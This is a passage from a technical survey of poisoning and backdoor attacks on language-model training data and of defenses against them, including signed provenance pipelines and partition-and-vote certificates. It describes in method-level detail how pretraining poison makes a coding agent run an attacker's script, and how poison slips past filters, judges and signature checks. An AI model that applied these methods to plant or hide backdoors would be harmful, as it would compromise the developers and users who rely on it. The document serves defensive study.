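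Even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful answers that the pretraining data never contained. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They trained small models on facts such as which drug causes heart failure, but removed every text that started from the harm and named a drug to cause it. The models could still work backwards from the harm to the drug, and after harmless fine-tuning they answered 43 percent of requests to cause harm. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 percent.

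Their own method inserts a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every hundred words of pretraining text. In the artificial world, it cut the 43 percent to 2 percent without reducing accuracy on safe questions. The verdicts come from a small classifier, so an attacker who found unsafe text that it misclassified could publish that text and have the developer's own software label it safe.

### How much planted text reaches the training data

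Anyone can try to write to pretraining data, but most of what they write will not get in. Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments would reach the corpus from about 0.13 percent of web pages, but that includes pages with no comment section, which an attacker can skip. About 4 percent of pages with a comment section would carry the planted text into the corpus, so an attacker would need roughly 6,300 comments to get 250 documents in.

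Most of the losses come from filtering. Only 28.8 percent of the extracted pages passed the rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4 percent of those passed the English checks, and 47.1 percent of the rest passed the quality classifier. Passing seems to depend much more on the page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed all three stages 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. An attacker would probably gain more from choosing good pages than from revising the comments.

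Many sites would still block the attempt. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comment systems, about 23 percent had forms that accepted comments without an account. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, so their figures don't account for comments that spam protection would block on live sites.

A developer could remove comments before training, give less weight to pages with open forms, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat new comments as suspect. These measures would not stop an attacker who publishes whole pages, which the study did not measure.

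### A backdoor planted through pretraining alone

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could survive clean post-training and control what an agent does. They trained models from scratch with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, in sizes of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. It then went through three clean stages:

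1. SFT on about 144,000 examples, half of them general and half on command-line tasks, apart from some 15,000 safety examples.
2. DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe responses.
3. RL on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

The finished agent turns requests into terminal commands. The backdoor makes it write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time without modifying the model again. The main trigger is a file path containing a certain company's name. The company's employees might type such a path themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything for the agent to read.

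The researchers compared two kinds of poison. *Demonstrations* are transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. *Declarations* are ordinary-looking documents, such as maintenance notes, that state the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter model poisoned with declarations produced the command within 32 tries for 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 3.2 percent for the one poisoned with demonstrations.

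The table shows the results for declarations, averaged over three training runs. In every column except the last, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 responses contains the command.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After RL, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
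| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Models pretrained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

### Why the backdoor appears after SFT

Hu and colleagues explain why clean training brings out a backdoor. A pretrained model may have learned from the poison that a certain kind of path goes with a certain command, but it has not yet learned the chat format used in the test or how to answer a request by writing a command. SFT teaches both. None of the clean examples contradicts the false association, so the model can apply its new skill to it.

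The individual runs support this account. The backdoor was visible before SFT in one of the three runs at 4 billion parameters, where the success rate was already 85 percent. In the other two, the rate was below 5 percent, so the averages in the table don't show how much the runs differed.

The same idea may explain why declarations worked better. Clean SFT contains thousands of conversations that teach the model how to reply. These could overwrite a pattern learned from transcripts, but they don't correct a statement about how some company's servers work. Hu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly. Tice's documents about well-behaved AI also teach behavior by describing it, so a developer and an attacker can use much the same technique.

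### What 32 tries measure

A success rate within 32 tries does not give the chance that a particular request leads to harm. If every response had the same independent probability *p* of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

With p = 2 percent, this is already 48 percent. Repeated sampling is unnecessary for the 4-billion-parameter model, since about half of its single responses contained the command. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the difference between 13.1 and 0.7 percent matters much more.

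Comparing the two measures also shows that the backdoor works often on some prompts and rarely or never on others. At 1.7 billion parameters, 10.9 percent of single responses contained the command. If that probability were the same for every prompt, 97.5 percent of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 51.9 percent did.

The researchers searched the responses for the command but did not run it, so neither measure includes what happens after the model writes it. A model judge concluded that 98.5 percent of the commands in a sample would work, but a real agent might run in a sandbox or ask the user to approve downloads.

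The type of request may explain part of the high success rate. The prompts with the company path were setup requests, and the published example asks for a remote setup script. The researchers tested a second trigger, a string of rare characters, on unrelated tasks that excluded requests to download or install anything. It succeeded only 10.5 percent of the time within 32 tries. Those tasks almost never produced the command without the trigger, but the researchers report no matching test of the setup requests with another company's name. The poison clearly caused the behavior, but without that test it is less clear how much depends on the name alone.

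### What moving safety to pretraining changes

The 0.1 percent of poison that Hu's attack needs amounts to about 500,000 documents. At Graf's rate for pages with comment sections, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million comments, and Hu's documents are several times longer than Graf's comments. Hu's attack never succeeded with 250 documents, which was enough for the simple backdoor in Souly's experiments. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the largest model produced the command within 32 tries for 1.4 percent of prompts.

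It is unknown how much poisoned data an attacker would need for a commercial model. Results varied widely between runs. One model trained with 50,000 poisoned documents had a stronger backdoor than the average of three models of the same size trained with 500,000, although its corpus was also smaller. Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters.

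Planting a refusal backdoor during SFT takes around a hundred examples, but the attacker has to get them into a particular dataset. Poisoning pretraining takes much more text but no special access. Moving some safety training to pretraining therefore makes the model depend less on the people who supply fine-tuning data and more on everyone who writes on the web.

Attackers who can write to the pretraining data would find it hard to outweigh the developer's safety text, which makes up about 1 percent of the data in Tice's experiment and much more in Maini's. They could more easily add an exception to the behavior that text teaches. Nobody seems to have tested safety pretraining on a corpus that also contains a backdoor. Hu's declarations look like routine technical notes, so a classifier that looks for harmful subjects would probably leave them unchanged.

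Teaching safety at several stages more clearly helps against damage from later fine-tuning than against backdoors. It can help against a backdoor if the attacker can't reach every stage and the clean data at the other stages affects the planted behavior. For example, clean preference training suppressed Sanderson's refusal backdoors from SFT. Hu's attacker reached only pretraining, but the backdoor survived two later stages that contained safety data because that data had nothing to do with file paths.

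Separate training stages also sometimes use data from the same authors. Maini, Tice, Sam, Shang and Li all used WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two public safety datasets, in post-training, and Tice's team used both datasets in SFT and DPO. An attacker who poisoned either one could reach two stages of Tice's pipeline.

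## Signing training data and recording its origin

Many developers use WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak because anyone can download them. A developer can look for poison in these datasets by reading the examples or running a classifier over them. The developer can also check each example's *provenance*, the record of where it came from, who handled it and how they changed it. *Authentication* is the narrower check that data comes from its stated source and that nobody has altered it since. Neither check would matter much if inspection reliably found poison, because a developer who knew that an example was harmless wouldn't need to know who wrote it.

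### What inspection misses

Phantom Transfer, an attack from early 2026, gives good reason to doubt that inspection can catch poisoned training data. The attacker gives a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love something, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and has it answer ordinary instructions. The attacker then removes the answers that mention the subject and publishes the rest. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 all gave more favorable answers about the subject after fine-tuning on such data.

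The researchers tested the attack against defenders with unrealistic advantages. They gave a language model judge the attack's subject and had it remove anything that could relate to it. In another test, a model paraphrased every example. Neither defense stopped the attack, and the researchers say they don't know what the poison consists of. They also made a backdoor in which mentioning Reagan made a model express more fondness for Catholicism. This kind of backdoor didn't work for every pair of subjects, and it failed when they swapped Reagan and Catholicism.

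These are opinions rather than safety behaviors, and the attack needs a lot of poisoned data. It used no trigger, so, as might be expected, its strength depended on the poisoned share of the dataset: 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Someone who can write 40 percent of a dataset is likely to be its publisher or whoever runs the model that generated it. Provenance records could identify either one, even when the text shows no sign of the attack.

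Many developers score fine-tuning examples for quality and discard the lowest-scoring ones. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* found that this removes much openly harmful text, which tends to score low, but is much worse at removing harmless-looking poisoned examples that weaken refusals, because their scores overlap with those of ordinary data. One filter discarded benign examples faster than harmful ones, so the harmful share of the remaining data rose.

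The researchers then had a language model rewrite poisoned examples to score well without losing their effect on the weights. More than 90 percent of the examples that began as openly harmful text survived a filter that discarded 90 percent of the data. The fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests averaged between 3.30 and 4.01 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

A quality score isn't designed to detect harm, but a separate harm classifier might catch some of these examples. A developer could also compute how each example would change the model's weights. The attack is designed to make that change similar to the one harmful data would cause, so the developer can measure the similarity, at least until attackers learn to disguise it.

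*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) showed that harmless-looking data can get harmful behavior past the checks on a commercial fine-tuning service.

### A signed pipeline for safety data

A developer who pays experts to write refusals may want to check, on the day of training, that nobody has added or changed any. In May 2025 the US agencies CISA and NSA, with partners in several other countries, recommended digital signatures for this purpose in guidance called *AI Data Security*. They recommended signing the data used for fine-tuning, alignment and human feedback, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision.

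A signature relies on a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one. The signer combines the hash with a private key to produce a signature that nobody can make without that key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A pipeline for safety data could then work as follows:

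1. **Hash each example.** Let *e* be the prompt, the response, the label and the intended use, in a fixed format so that the same content always gives the same bytes. The hash is h = H(e).
2. **Sign it.** The writer computes Sign(k, h) with a private key *k*. A reviewer who approves the example adds a second signature with a different key.
3. **Record each transformation.** A program that turns *e* into a new version *e′* signs a record containing H(e), H(e′), the hash of the program itself, its settings and the date.
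4. **Restrict who may sign.** A policy lists which keys may write, review or transform examples. The keys stay in hardware that can use them but never reveals them.
5. **Verify before training.** The training program recomputes each hash from the bytes it is about to use. It rejects any example without an unbroken chain of records back to an authorized writer.

Preference datasets contain harmful responses on purpose, so the signature has to cover the label and the intended use as well as the text. If it covered only the text, an attacker could swap the labels on a pair, as Rando and Tramèr did, or move a rejected response into the supervised fine-tuning set without invalidating any signature.

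A developer who signs only individual examples can't tell whether any are missing, so they should also sign a manifest, a list of every hash in the dataset. A hash tree reduces this list to a single hash by hashing the hashes in pairs and repeating the process on the results until one is left. For a set the size of Olmo's 89,642 safety prompts, the hashes take up less than 3 megabytes, and proving that an example belongs to the set takes at most 17 other hashes. The computing is therefore a very small part of the work, most of which is managing keys and reviewers.

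Existing standards cover some of these steps for software and finished models. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a signed record of how a build system produced a piece of software, including the source code and settings it used. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification describes how to sign a manifest of a model's files. A developer could adapt SLSA by treating the raw examples as source code, the filtering program as the build system and the final training file as the product.

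If a writer's key turns out to be stolen, the developer can also use the records to find and remove all data signed with that key, along with anything derived from that data, and then retrain the model.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that someone who could use a particular private key signed these exact bytes. That person may not be the key's owner, may be dishonest, and may have signed a harmful example. The signer can also put false statements in the record, such as naming a source that never supplied the data.

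The table shows which changes each of the two kinds of signature detects. Every row except the fourth assumes that the attacker can't sign a new manifest.

| Change | Signatures on single examples | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a response after signing | Detected | Detected |
| Deleting some of the refusals | Missed | Detected |
| Repeating one signed example 50 times | Missed | Detected |
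| Adding a poisoned example with authorized keys | Missed | Missed |
| Editing the model's weights after training | Missed | Missed |

Data can be harmful even when its origin is certain. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of xAI's model Grok 4. It was trained on public posts from X that included many jailbreaks by one well-known author, and afterwards a short prompt could remove its safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that the author intended this. Valid signatures on the posts would have made no difference, because it was already clear who wrote them.

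### Valid records on malicious packages

Software publishers already use signed records of origin, and attackers have obtained such records for malware. Publishers can release packages to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, through an automated job on GitHub, where they store their source code. The job authenticates to npm, and the published package carries a signed record of the repository and job that produced it.

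On June 1, 2026, attackers used this system to publish malicious versions of 32 packages belonging to Red Hat, a software company. The code stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. Microsoft (2026) investigated the attack, known as Miasma, and confirmed that the packages carried "authentic provenance signatures".

According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), a malicious code editor extension led to the compromise of a GitHub account on May 29. The attackers used the account to push unauthorized changes to Red Hat's repositories, so they did not need to break the signature system.

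*Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"*, an analysis by the security firm SafeDep, explains how those changes led to valid records. npm checked a publishing job's repository and filename, but not its branch, the version of the code that the job ran from. The attackers created temporary branches, rewrote the publishing job there and ran it. The repository and filename still matched the ones npm had on file, so npm let the job publish.

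The signed records contained evidence of the attack. For one package, the last clean version came from the main branch and the next version came from a temporary branch with a random-looking name. SafeDep points out that npm's signature check still reports the malicious versions as verified, because it doesn't test whether anyone authorized the build. A rule that only the main branch may publish would have rejected those versions. Users of SLSA are supposed to compare each record with the values they expect, but nobody had set an expected value for the branch here.

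The malware also tried to spread by republishing other packages with what Microsoft calls forged provenance. Both investigations found that it used Sigstore, a public signing service, for this. "Forged" therefore seems to mean that the signatures were valid but the records made a package look legitimate when it was not.

An attacker could tamper with safety data in a similar way by using an engineer's account to run an altered copy of the program that assembles the dataset. This copy could add 90 poisoned examples like Sanderson's and sign the result. To prevent this, the policy in step 4 has to list the exact version of the program that may sign, and someone other than its programmer has to approve each new version.

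Red Hat also had a protection that didn't depend on signatures. Before deploying packages to its web console, it removes scripts that run during installation, and the malware started from such a script. Red Hat adds that it released no new version of the console during the attack. A developer could likewise keep screening signed training examples for harmful content, since signature checks and content screening fail for different reasons.

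### Crowdsourced data and insiders

Most people who rate a chatbot's answers don't have signing keys, and a developer could hardly require them to get some, so the service can sign each contribution when it arrives. The signature proves that the service recorded those bytes under a certain account and that nobody has changed them since.

Signing doesn't protect against attacks by contributors, as in Hillel's experiment on ratings and Huang's on jailbreak submissions. Every poisoned contribution in those experiments would have had a valid signature. But with records of where the data came from, a developer who found one false claim could look up everything else from the same account. However, these records tie people to their conversations for as long as the developer keeps them. Random account numbers would reduce this problem, although the conversations themselves may identify people.

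Some public datasets list web addresses instead of the pages themselves, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. *AI Data Security* recommends attaching a hash to each item, which lets a developer check that the text is the same as when the dataset was compiled. This detects later substitutions, but not poison that was already on the page when the dataset was compiled.

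Banerjee argues that poisoning post-training data requires insider access because most of this data comes from private sources. For developers whose data is private, the main threat is employees, contractors and anyone who has hacked their accounts. Insiders can study the developer's filters and write examples to pass them, and some are authorized to sign training data.

Requiring a reviewer's signature forces an attacker to compromise two people instead of one, and it creates a record of who approved what. It won't help much against poisoned data that looks harmless to the reviewer, such as the examples that create Chen, Li and colleagues' prompt-injection backdoor.

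Records can also name the wrong person. The malicious changes to Red Hat's code carried a real engineer's name, but they were unsigned, and SafeDep notes that anyone can put any name on a change. A signature would have been stronger evidence of who made them, but malware on the engineer's computer might have been able to use the signing key. Some hardware keys make this harder by requiring a touch for each signature. Writers could avoid thousands of touches by signing in batches, but they would then need to check that each batch contained only their own examples.

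### Examples written by another model

When a model writes the safety data, the developer's pipeline can sign each example along with the hash of the model's weights, its prompt and its settings. Even if this record is accurate, the signature identifies the pipeline that produced the text but not everything that influenced the text.

In Huang's attack on safety classifiers, for instance, the developer's own software would have signed the poisoned variants, even though an instruction in an attacker's submission determined their content. A stricter policy would adapt Shkolnikov's rule for prompts and give each generated example *y* the lowest trust level among its inputs:

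trust(y) = min [ trust(prompt), trust(source text), trust(generator) ].

A variant of a stranger's jailbreak would then be trusted no more than the stranger. The generator's own trust level is harder to set. The generator learned from the public web, so under a strict reading everything it writes has the trust level of the public web, even refusals based on the developer's own policy. At some point the developer has to decide to trust the generator, because signing its output doesn't show that it is trustworthy.

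A model can pass on traits that nobody can see in its text. Banerjee cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model prompted to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. An attacker could use this effect, called subliminal learning, by getting a developer to train on text from a compromised version of the developer's own model.

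Subliminal learning works only when the generator and the model trained on its output share a base model, so using a generator from another family would prevent it. But Phantom Transfer worked across families, so changing the generator is not a general solution. In both experiments, the trait came from a system prompt that didn't appear in the training data. A transformation record that included the prompt would have revealed this, provided that a trustworthy program made the record. If the attacker had instead trained the trait into the generator's weights, the record would have contained only an ordinary prompt and the hash of a compromised model.

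### Linking the data to the finished model

Signed data protects a model only if the developer trains on that data and nobody changes the weights afterwards. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could give an agent model a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, without changing the training data. Frontier AI agents identified the unusual edits.

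Banerjee considers direct changes to weights a lower priority because they are fairly easy to detect, but his examples are crude changes, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. A developer can detect even a tiny edit by recording a hash of the weights after training and regularly comparing it with the hash of the model in use. Banerjee recommends this check as a defense against an attacker who replaces the whole model.

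People who download a model know less about its training because they didn't see it happen. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which involved three of the same researchers, studies one such attack in detail.

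In that study, the attacker fine-tunes an open model on transcripts of coding work, some of them poisoned, and publishes the model. When the agent later reads something that contains the trigger, such as a file search result, the model requests an action the attacker chose. The agent software carries out that action with its own permissions, which are often the same as the user's.

The attack succeeded up to 96.2 percent of the time in tests on two models and three agent programs. Poisoned SFT made the models worse at coding, but a short period of RL restored most or all of that ability without removing the backdoor. Some poisoned models did better than the originals on standard tests, which gives people a reason to download them.

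The attacker could sign such a model, and the signature would prove only that the download matches the upload. The original developer's signatures on its safety data would not help either, because the attacker added the poison later. Someone who could read the training data would have a better chance of finding the poison, because the poisoned transcripts include reasoning in which the model acknowledges the trigger. Syros and colleagues found that the attack almost stopped working without that reasoning. But people who download a model often get only the weights.

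Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address this gap in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They propose that a trainer prove to an outside verifier which data produced a model:

- The trainer commits in advance to the random seed for the training run and can't pick a more convenient one afterwards.
- The trainer gives the verifier a transcript with the data, the code and checkpoints from along the way.
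- The verifier repeats parts of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results.
- The verifier also tests for overfitting. Models temporarily do better on examples they have just seen, so the absence of this effect suggests that the trainer listed an example without using it.

These checks caught many kinds of cheating, including every attack then known against an earlier kind of proof. They seem less suited to finding a small amount of poison. If a trainer hides extra examples in one of 100 segments and the verifier repeats 10 at random, the chance of checking that segment is 10 percent. Honest runs also diverge slightly on different computers, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, and the effect of a few hidden examples might be small enough to pass. If the trainer openly lists the poisoned examples, the proof succeeds, and someone still has to recognize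 them as poisoned.

A developer with a complete and protected dataset could also run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehavior, as Banerjee suggests. This could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger if the poisoned examples contain the trigger, as Sanderson's do. The test would take little compute for Sanderson's 24,500 SFT examples but a great deal for a pretraining corpus. Banerjee adds that the developer might need to know what kind of misbehavior to look for.

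The test would probably miss Huang's omission attack, because its poisoned examples leave out the trigger. It would probably also miss the Phantom Transfer backdoor, since the prompts used to plant it have no visible connection to Reagan.

### What developers have disclosed

No leading AI developer appears to have said publicly that it signs its safety examples or stores them separately from other training data. Some may do so privately, since companies have good reasons not to describe their internal security in detail. Banerjee considers defenses against tampering with models and their data generally underdeveloped. Developers routinely save checkpoints that could reveal crude changes to the weights, but Banerjee suspects some may be moving too fast to check them.

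A developer that already publishes its training data could add a signed manifest with little extra work. One that keeps its data private could publish the number at the top of the hash tree before releasing a model. That number would not reveal the examples, but an auditor with access to the data could later use it to confirm that the developer had not changed the set.

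## Limiting how far unverified data can change a model

A developer that signs its own safety examples will usually still want to train on public datasets, user ratings and other data that nobody has checked. It can accept that some of this data may be poisoned and try to limit how much the poison can change the model. In some cases researchers can provide a *certificate*, a proof that changing up to a stated number of training examples cannot change a given model output.

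### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets certificates by training many models on separate data. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* parts, and the developer trains one model on each part. The models vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Each example affects only one model, so adding or deleting one changes at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 to refuse a harmful request. An attacker who adds nine examples can at worst turn nine refusals into votes to comply, which leaves 26 to 24, and the system still refuses. A tenth example makes it 25 to 25. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two answers, the certificate is

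(n₁ − n₂ − b)/2, rounded down,

where b is 0 if the leading answer wins ties and 1 if it loses them. The developer here could break ties in favor of refusing, which would raise the certificate from nine to ten. Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because the new version may go into a different part. A certificate of nine therefore covers only four alterations.

The certificate also holds for prompts that contain a trigger, since the models vote on any prompt they receive without anyone having to identify the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on a cleanly trained model. The trigger in Guo's attack on RLVR would not fully meet this condition, because it was a mild jailbreak even before training.

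Certificates are conservative because they are calculated as if a single poisoned example gave the attacker complete control of a model. Souly and colleagues needed at least 50 poisoned examples to make their German backdoor reliable. If each model required that many, an attacker would need about 1,300 to control a majority (26) of 50 models.

Using more models allows a larger certificate, up to half the number of models, but leaves each model with less data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the number of added or deleted examples at which half the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

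| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

On the photographs, going from 50 to 250 models worsened both accuracy and the certificate. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from far fewer parts by analyzing how each model responds to changed labels, instead of assuming that one changed label controls it. The method works only against attackers who change nothing but labels.

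Splitting the data may still be close to the best possible defense. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to get an answer right, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of *N* can withstand is at most proportional to *N/n*. If this is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the limit when the developer uses the most data-efficient learner. Pretrained language models can learn to refuse from few examples, so they should suit the method well. At 100 examples per model, Olmo's 89,642 safety prompts would be enough for 896 models and a certificate of up to 448 poisoned examples. But all 896 would start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could change every vote.

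A developer could also put all the data from one account into the same part. Hillel's attacker would then control one vote no matter how many ratings they submitted, although an attacker with many accounts would get many votes. A developer could also keep all the variants of a jailbreak submission together. Huang's 18 poisoned submissions would then change at most 18 votes, so if 37 safety classifiers would otherwise agree, at least 19 would still vote correctly and outvote the rest. Each classifier would have only about 160 of the 6,000 training examples. Nobody seems to have tested this against either attack.

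### Certificates for generated text

Voting is harder when the output is a long text, because each token a model writes affects the ones that follow. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on one token at a time and add the winner to every model's context before the next vote. They define two properties for a given prompt and at most *k* changes to the training data:

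- *Stability* means that none of the first *L* tokens of the answer can change.
- *Validity* means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

Validity usually allows a larger certificate. For example, 50 models might vote on the first word of an answer, with 35 votes for "Sorry", 15 for "I" and none for "Sure". Changing ten votes would tie "I" with "Sorry", but "I" might begin an equally good refusal. The attacker has to change 18 votes to put "Sure" ahead of both, leaving 18 votes for "Sure", 17 for "Sorry" and 15 for "I". Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm finds this minimum by repeatedly taking votes from whichever tokens are in the lead.

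Their strongest results are for tool calls. They divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and used supervised fine-tuning to train each copy on its 100 examples. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the correct tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. A certificate guarantees only that a limited amount of poisoned data did not determine the system's choice, so the choice may still be wrong.

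This protection takes a lot of computation. Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. A developer with enough GPUs could run them all at once, but would still need the computation for all 500. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the system up to 5.9 times faster, but the median certificate fell to 163 and accuracy to 54 percent.

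For preference training, Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness into 20 parts and ran DPO on each. With 20 votes, the certificate can cover at most nine changes. The table shows the results of basic voting for one and nine changes.

| Model | First token cannot change (1 / 9 changes) | Average number of tokens that cannot change (1 / 9) | First token of a chosen unsafe answer ruled out (9) |
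|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 94.6% / 45.5% | 6.1 / 0.5 | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.3% / 9.6% | 5.8 / 0.3 | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 91.8% / 22.5% | 6.3 / 0.5 | 38.6% |

Adding a run-off between the leading tokens raised first-token stability at nine changes to between 42 and 62 percent, but the guaranteed text was still only about one token long. The guarantee in the last column rules out only one particular unsafe answer, so a model could still comply with the same request in other words.

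Ghitu and Wicker also report validity above 90 percent at nine changes. This figure is from a collective certificate, which bounds how many prompts in a batch of 100 a single poisoned dataset could affect, so it does not guarantee that any particular prompt is unaffected. As printed, the certificate's formula restricts the attacker to models that already vote for the harmful token, which is the reverse of what the accompanying proof describes. This is probably a misprint, but someone should check the collective results.

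They conclude that SFT is "substantially more secure and stable" than methods such as DPO, but their experiments don't compare the two fairly. The SFT models chose between tools, while the DPO models held conversations. The SFT system also had 500 votes, compared with 20 for the DPO system, so its certificates could be far larger regardless of the training method. A fair test would train the same number of models on the same task with both methods.

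The certificate for tool calls covers a realistic number of poisoned examples, since about 100 can plant a refusal backdoor during SFT, but nobody has shown that refusals would get a certificate of the same size. The certificate for preference training is much too small. *SAFER* (2025) cites a DPO backdoor that required poisoning 0.5 percent of the preference data, which would be about 212 pairs in a set of 42,500. To certify an answer against that many changes, a developer would need to train at least 425 models on 100 pairs each, and they would all have to agree.

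Voting may help even where no certificate applies. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of the preference data, so every part of the data would have contained poison. The poison trained the model to mention a company, a politician or a political topic when it saw a trigger. Where the attack was strongest, the trigger raised the rate of these mentions by 48.9 percentage points in a single model and 5.7 points in the vote. However, each voting model was trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, which may explain some of the difference.

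Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify answers without an ensemble. They compute a region that must contain a single model's weights after training, whatever the attacker changes within the limit. If all the weights in that region lead to the same answer, that answer is certified. The calculation has to allow for poison at every training step, so the region could become too large to be useful in a long training run.

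### Judging unverified data with a small trusted set

Partition and vote treats every example as equally suspect. A developer with a small trusted set, perhaps one it signed, could use that set to judge the rest of the data. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied how much this can achieve in theory in *Learning from Untrusted Data*.

Suppose a share α of the data is genuine and an attacker can write the rest. If α is one half, the attacker can submit a shifted copy of the genuine data, and no algorithm can tell which half is real. An algorithm can still produce a short list of answers that includes a good one. Choosing from a list of *m* answers takes about log *m* trusted examples. For estimating an average, the error is about σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data. If α is 0.2, that is about 2.2σ.

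The result is strong for averages but doesn't help much with backdoors. It relies on the fact that poison can shift the average only a little if it looks like the genuine data. A backdoor can completely change the response to one trigger while barely affecting the average. The theory also assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) still deals with averages and notes that the best possible error with a small trusted set was an open question.

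Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use a trusted set in federated learning, where contributors train on their own data and send the developer changes to the weights instead of examples. The developer computes its own update g₀ from the trusted set and gives contributor i's update gᵢ the trust score

tᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)),

where cos measures how closely the two updates agree in direction. An update that is at right angles to the developer's or points away from it counts for nothing. The developer rescales the other updates to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge one, and averages them with the trust scores as weights.

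FLTrust needed fewer than 100 trusted examples and worked when 40 to 60 percent of the contributors were malicious and adapted their attack to it. With 60 percent malicious contributors, a digit classifier trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 4 percent, the same as ordinary averaging achieved without an attack. Cao and colleagues tested only classifiers for images and for people's physical activities.

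Refusals may be harder to protect this way. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested six federated-learning defenses against contributors who trained a language model to answer harmful requests. The attack reduced the model's safety by up to 70 percent, and the defenses restored at most 4 percentage points. Ye and colleagues explain that honest contributors also teach the model to answer directly and in detail, so their updates look much like the attackers'. Briefly fine-tuning the model after the attack, on refusals and ordinary answers that the developer controlled, worked far better and improved safety by up to 69 points. However, the attack had no trigger, so the developer's refusals directly contradicted what it had taught the model.

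A trusted set full of refusals might help FLTrust recognize such attackers, but no one seems to have tested this. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a classifier to recognize malicious updates, though the classifier would probably have trouble with attacks unlike those it was trained on.

*SEAL* (2024) uses a trusted safety set to select individual fine-tuning examples. It looks for a weight wᵢ for each example such that

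w minimizes L_trusted(θ(w)), where θ(w) minimizes Σ wᵢ [−log π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

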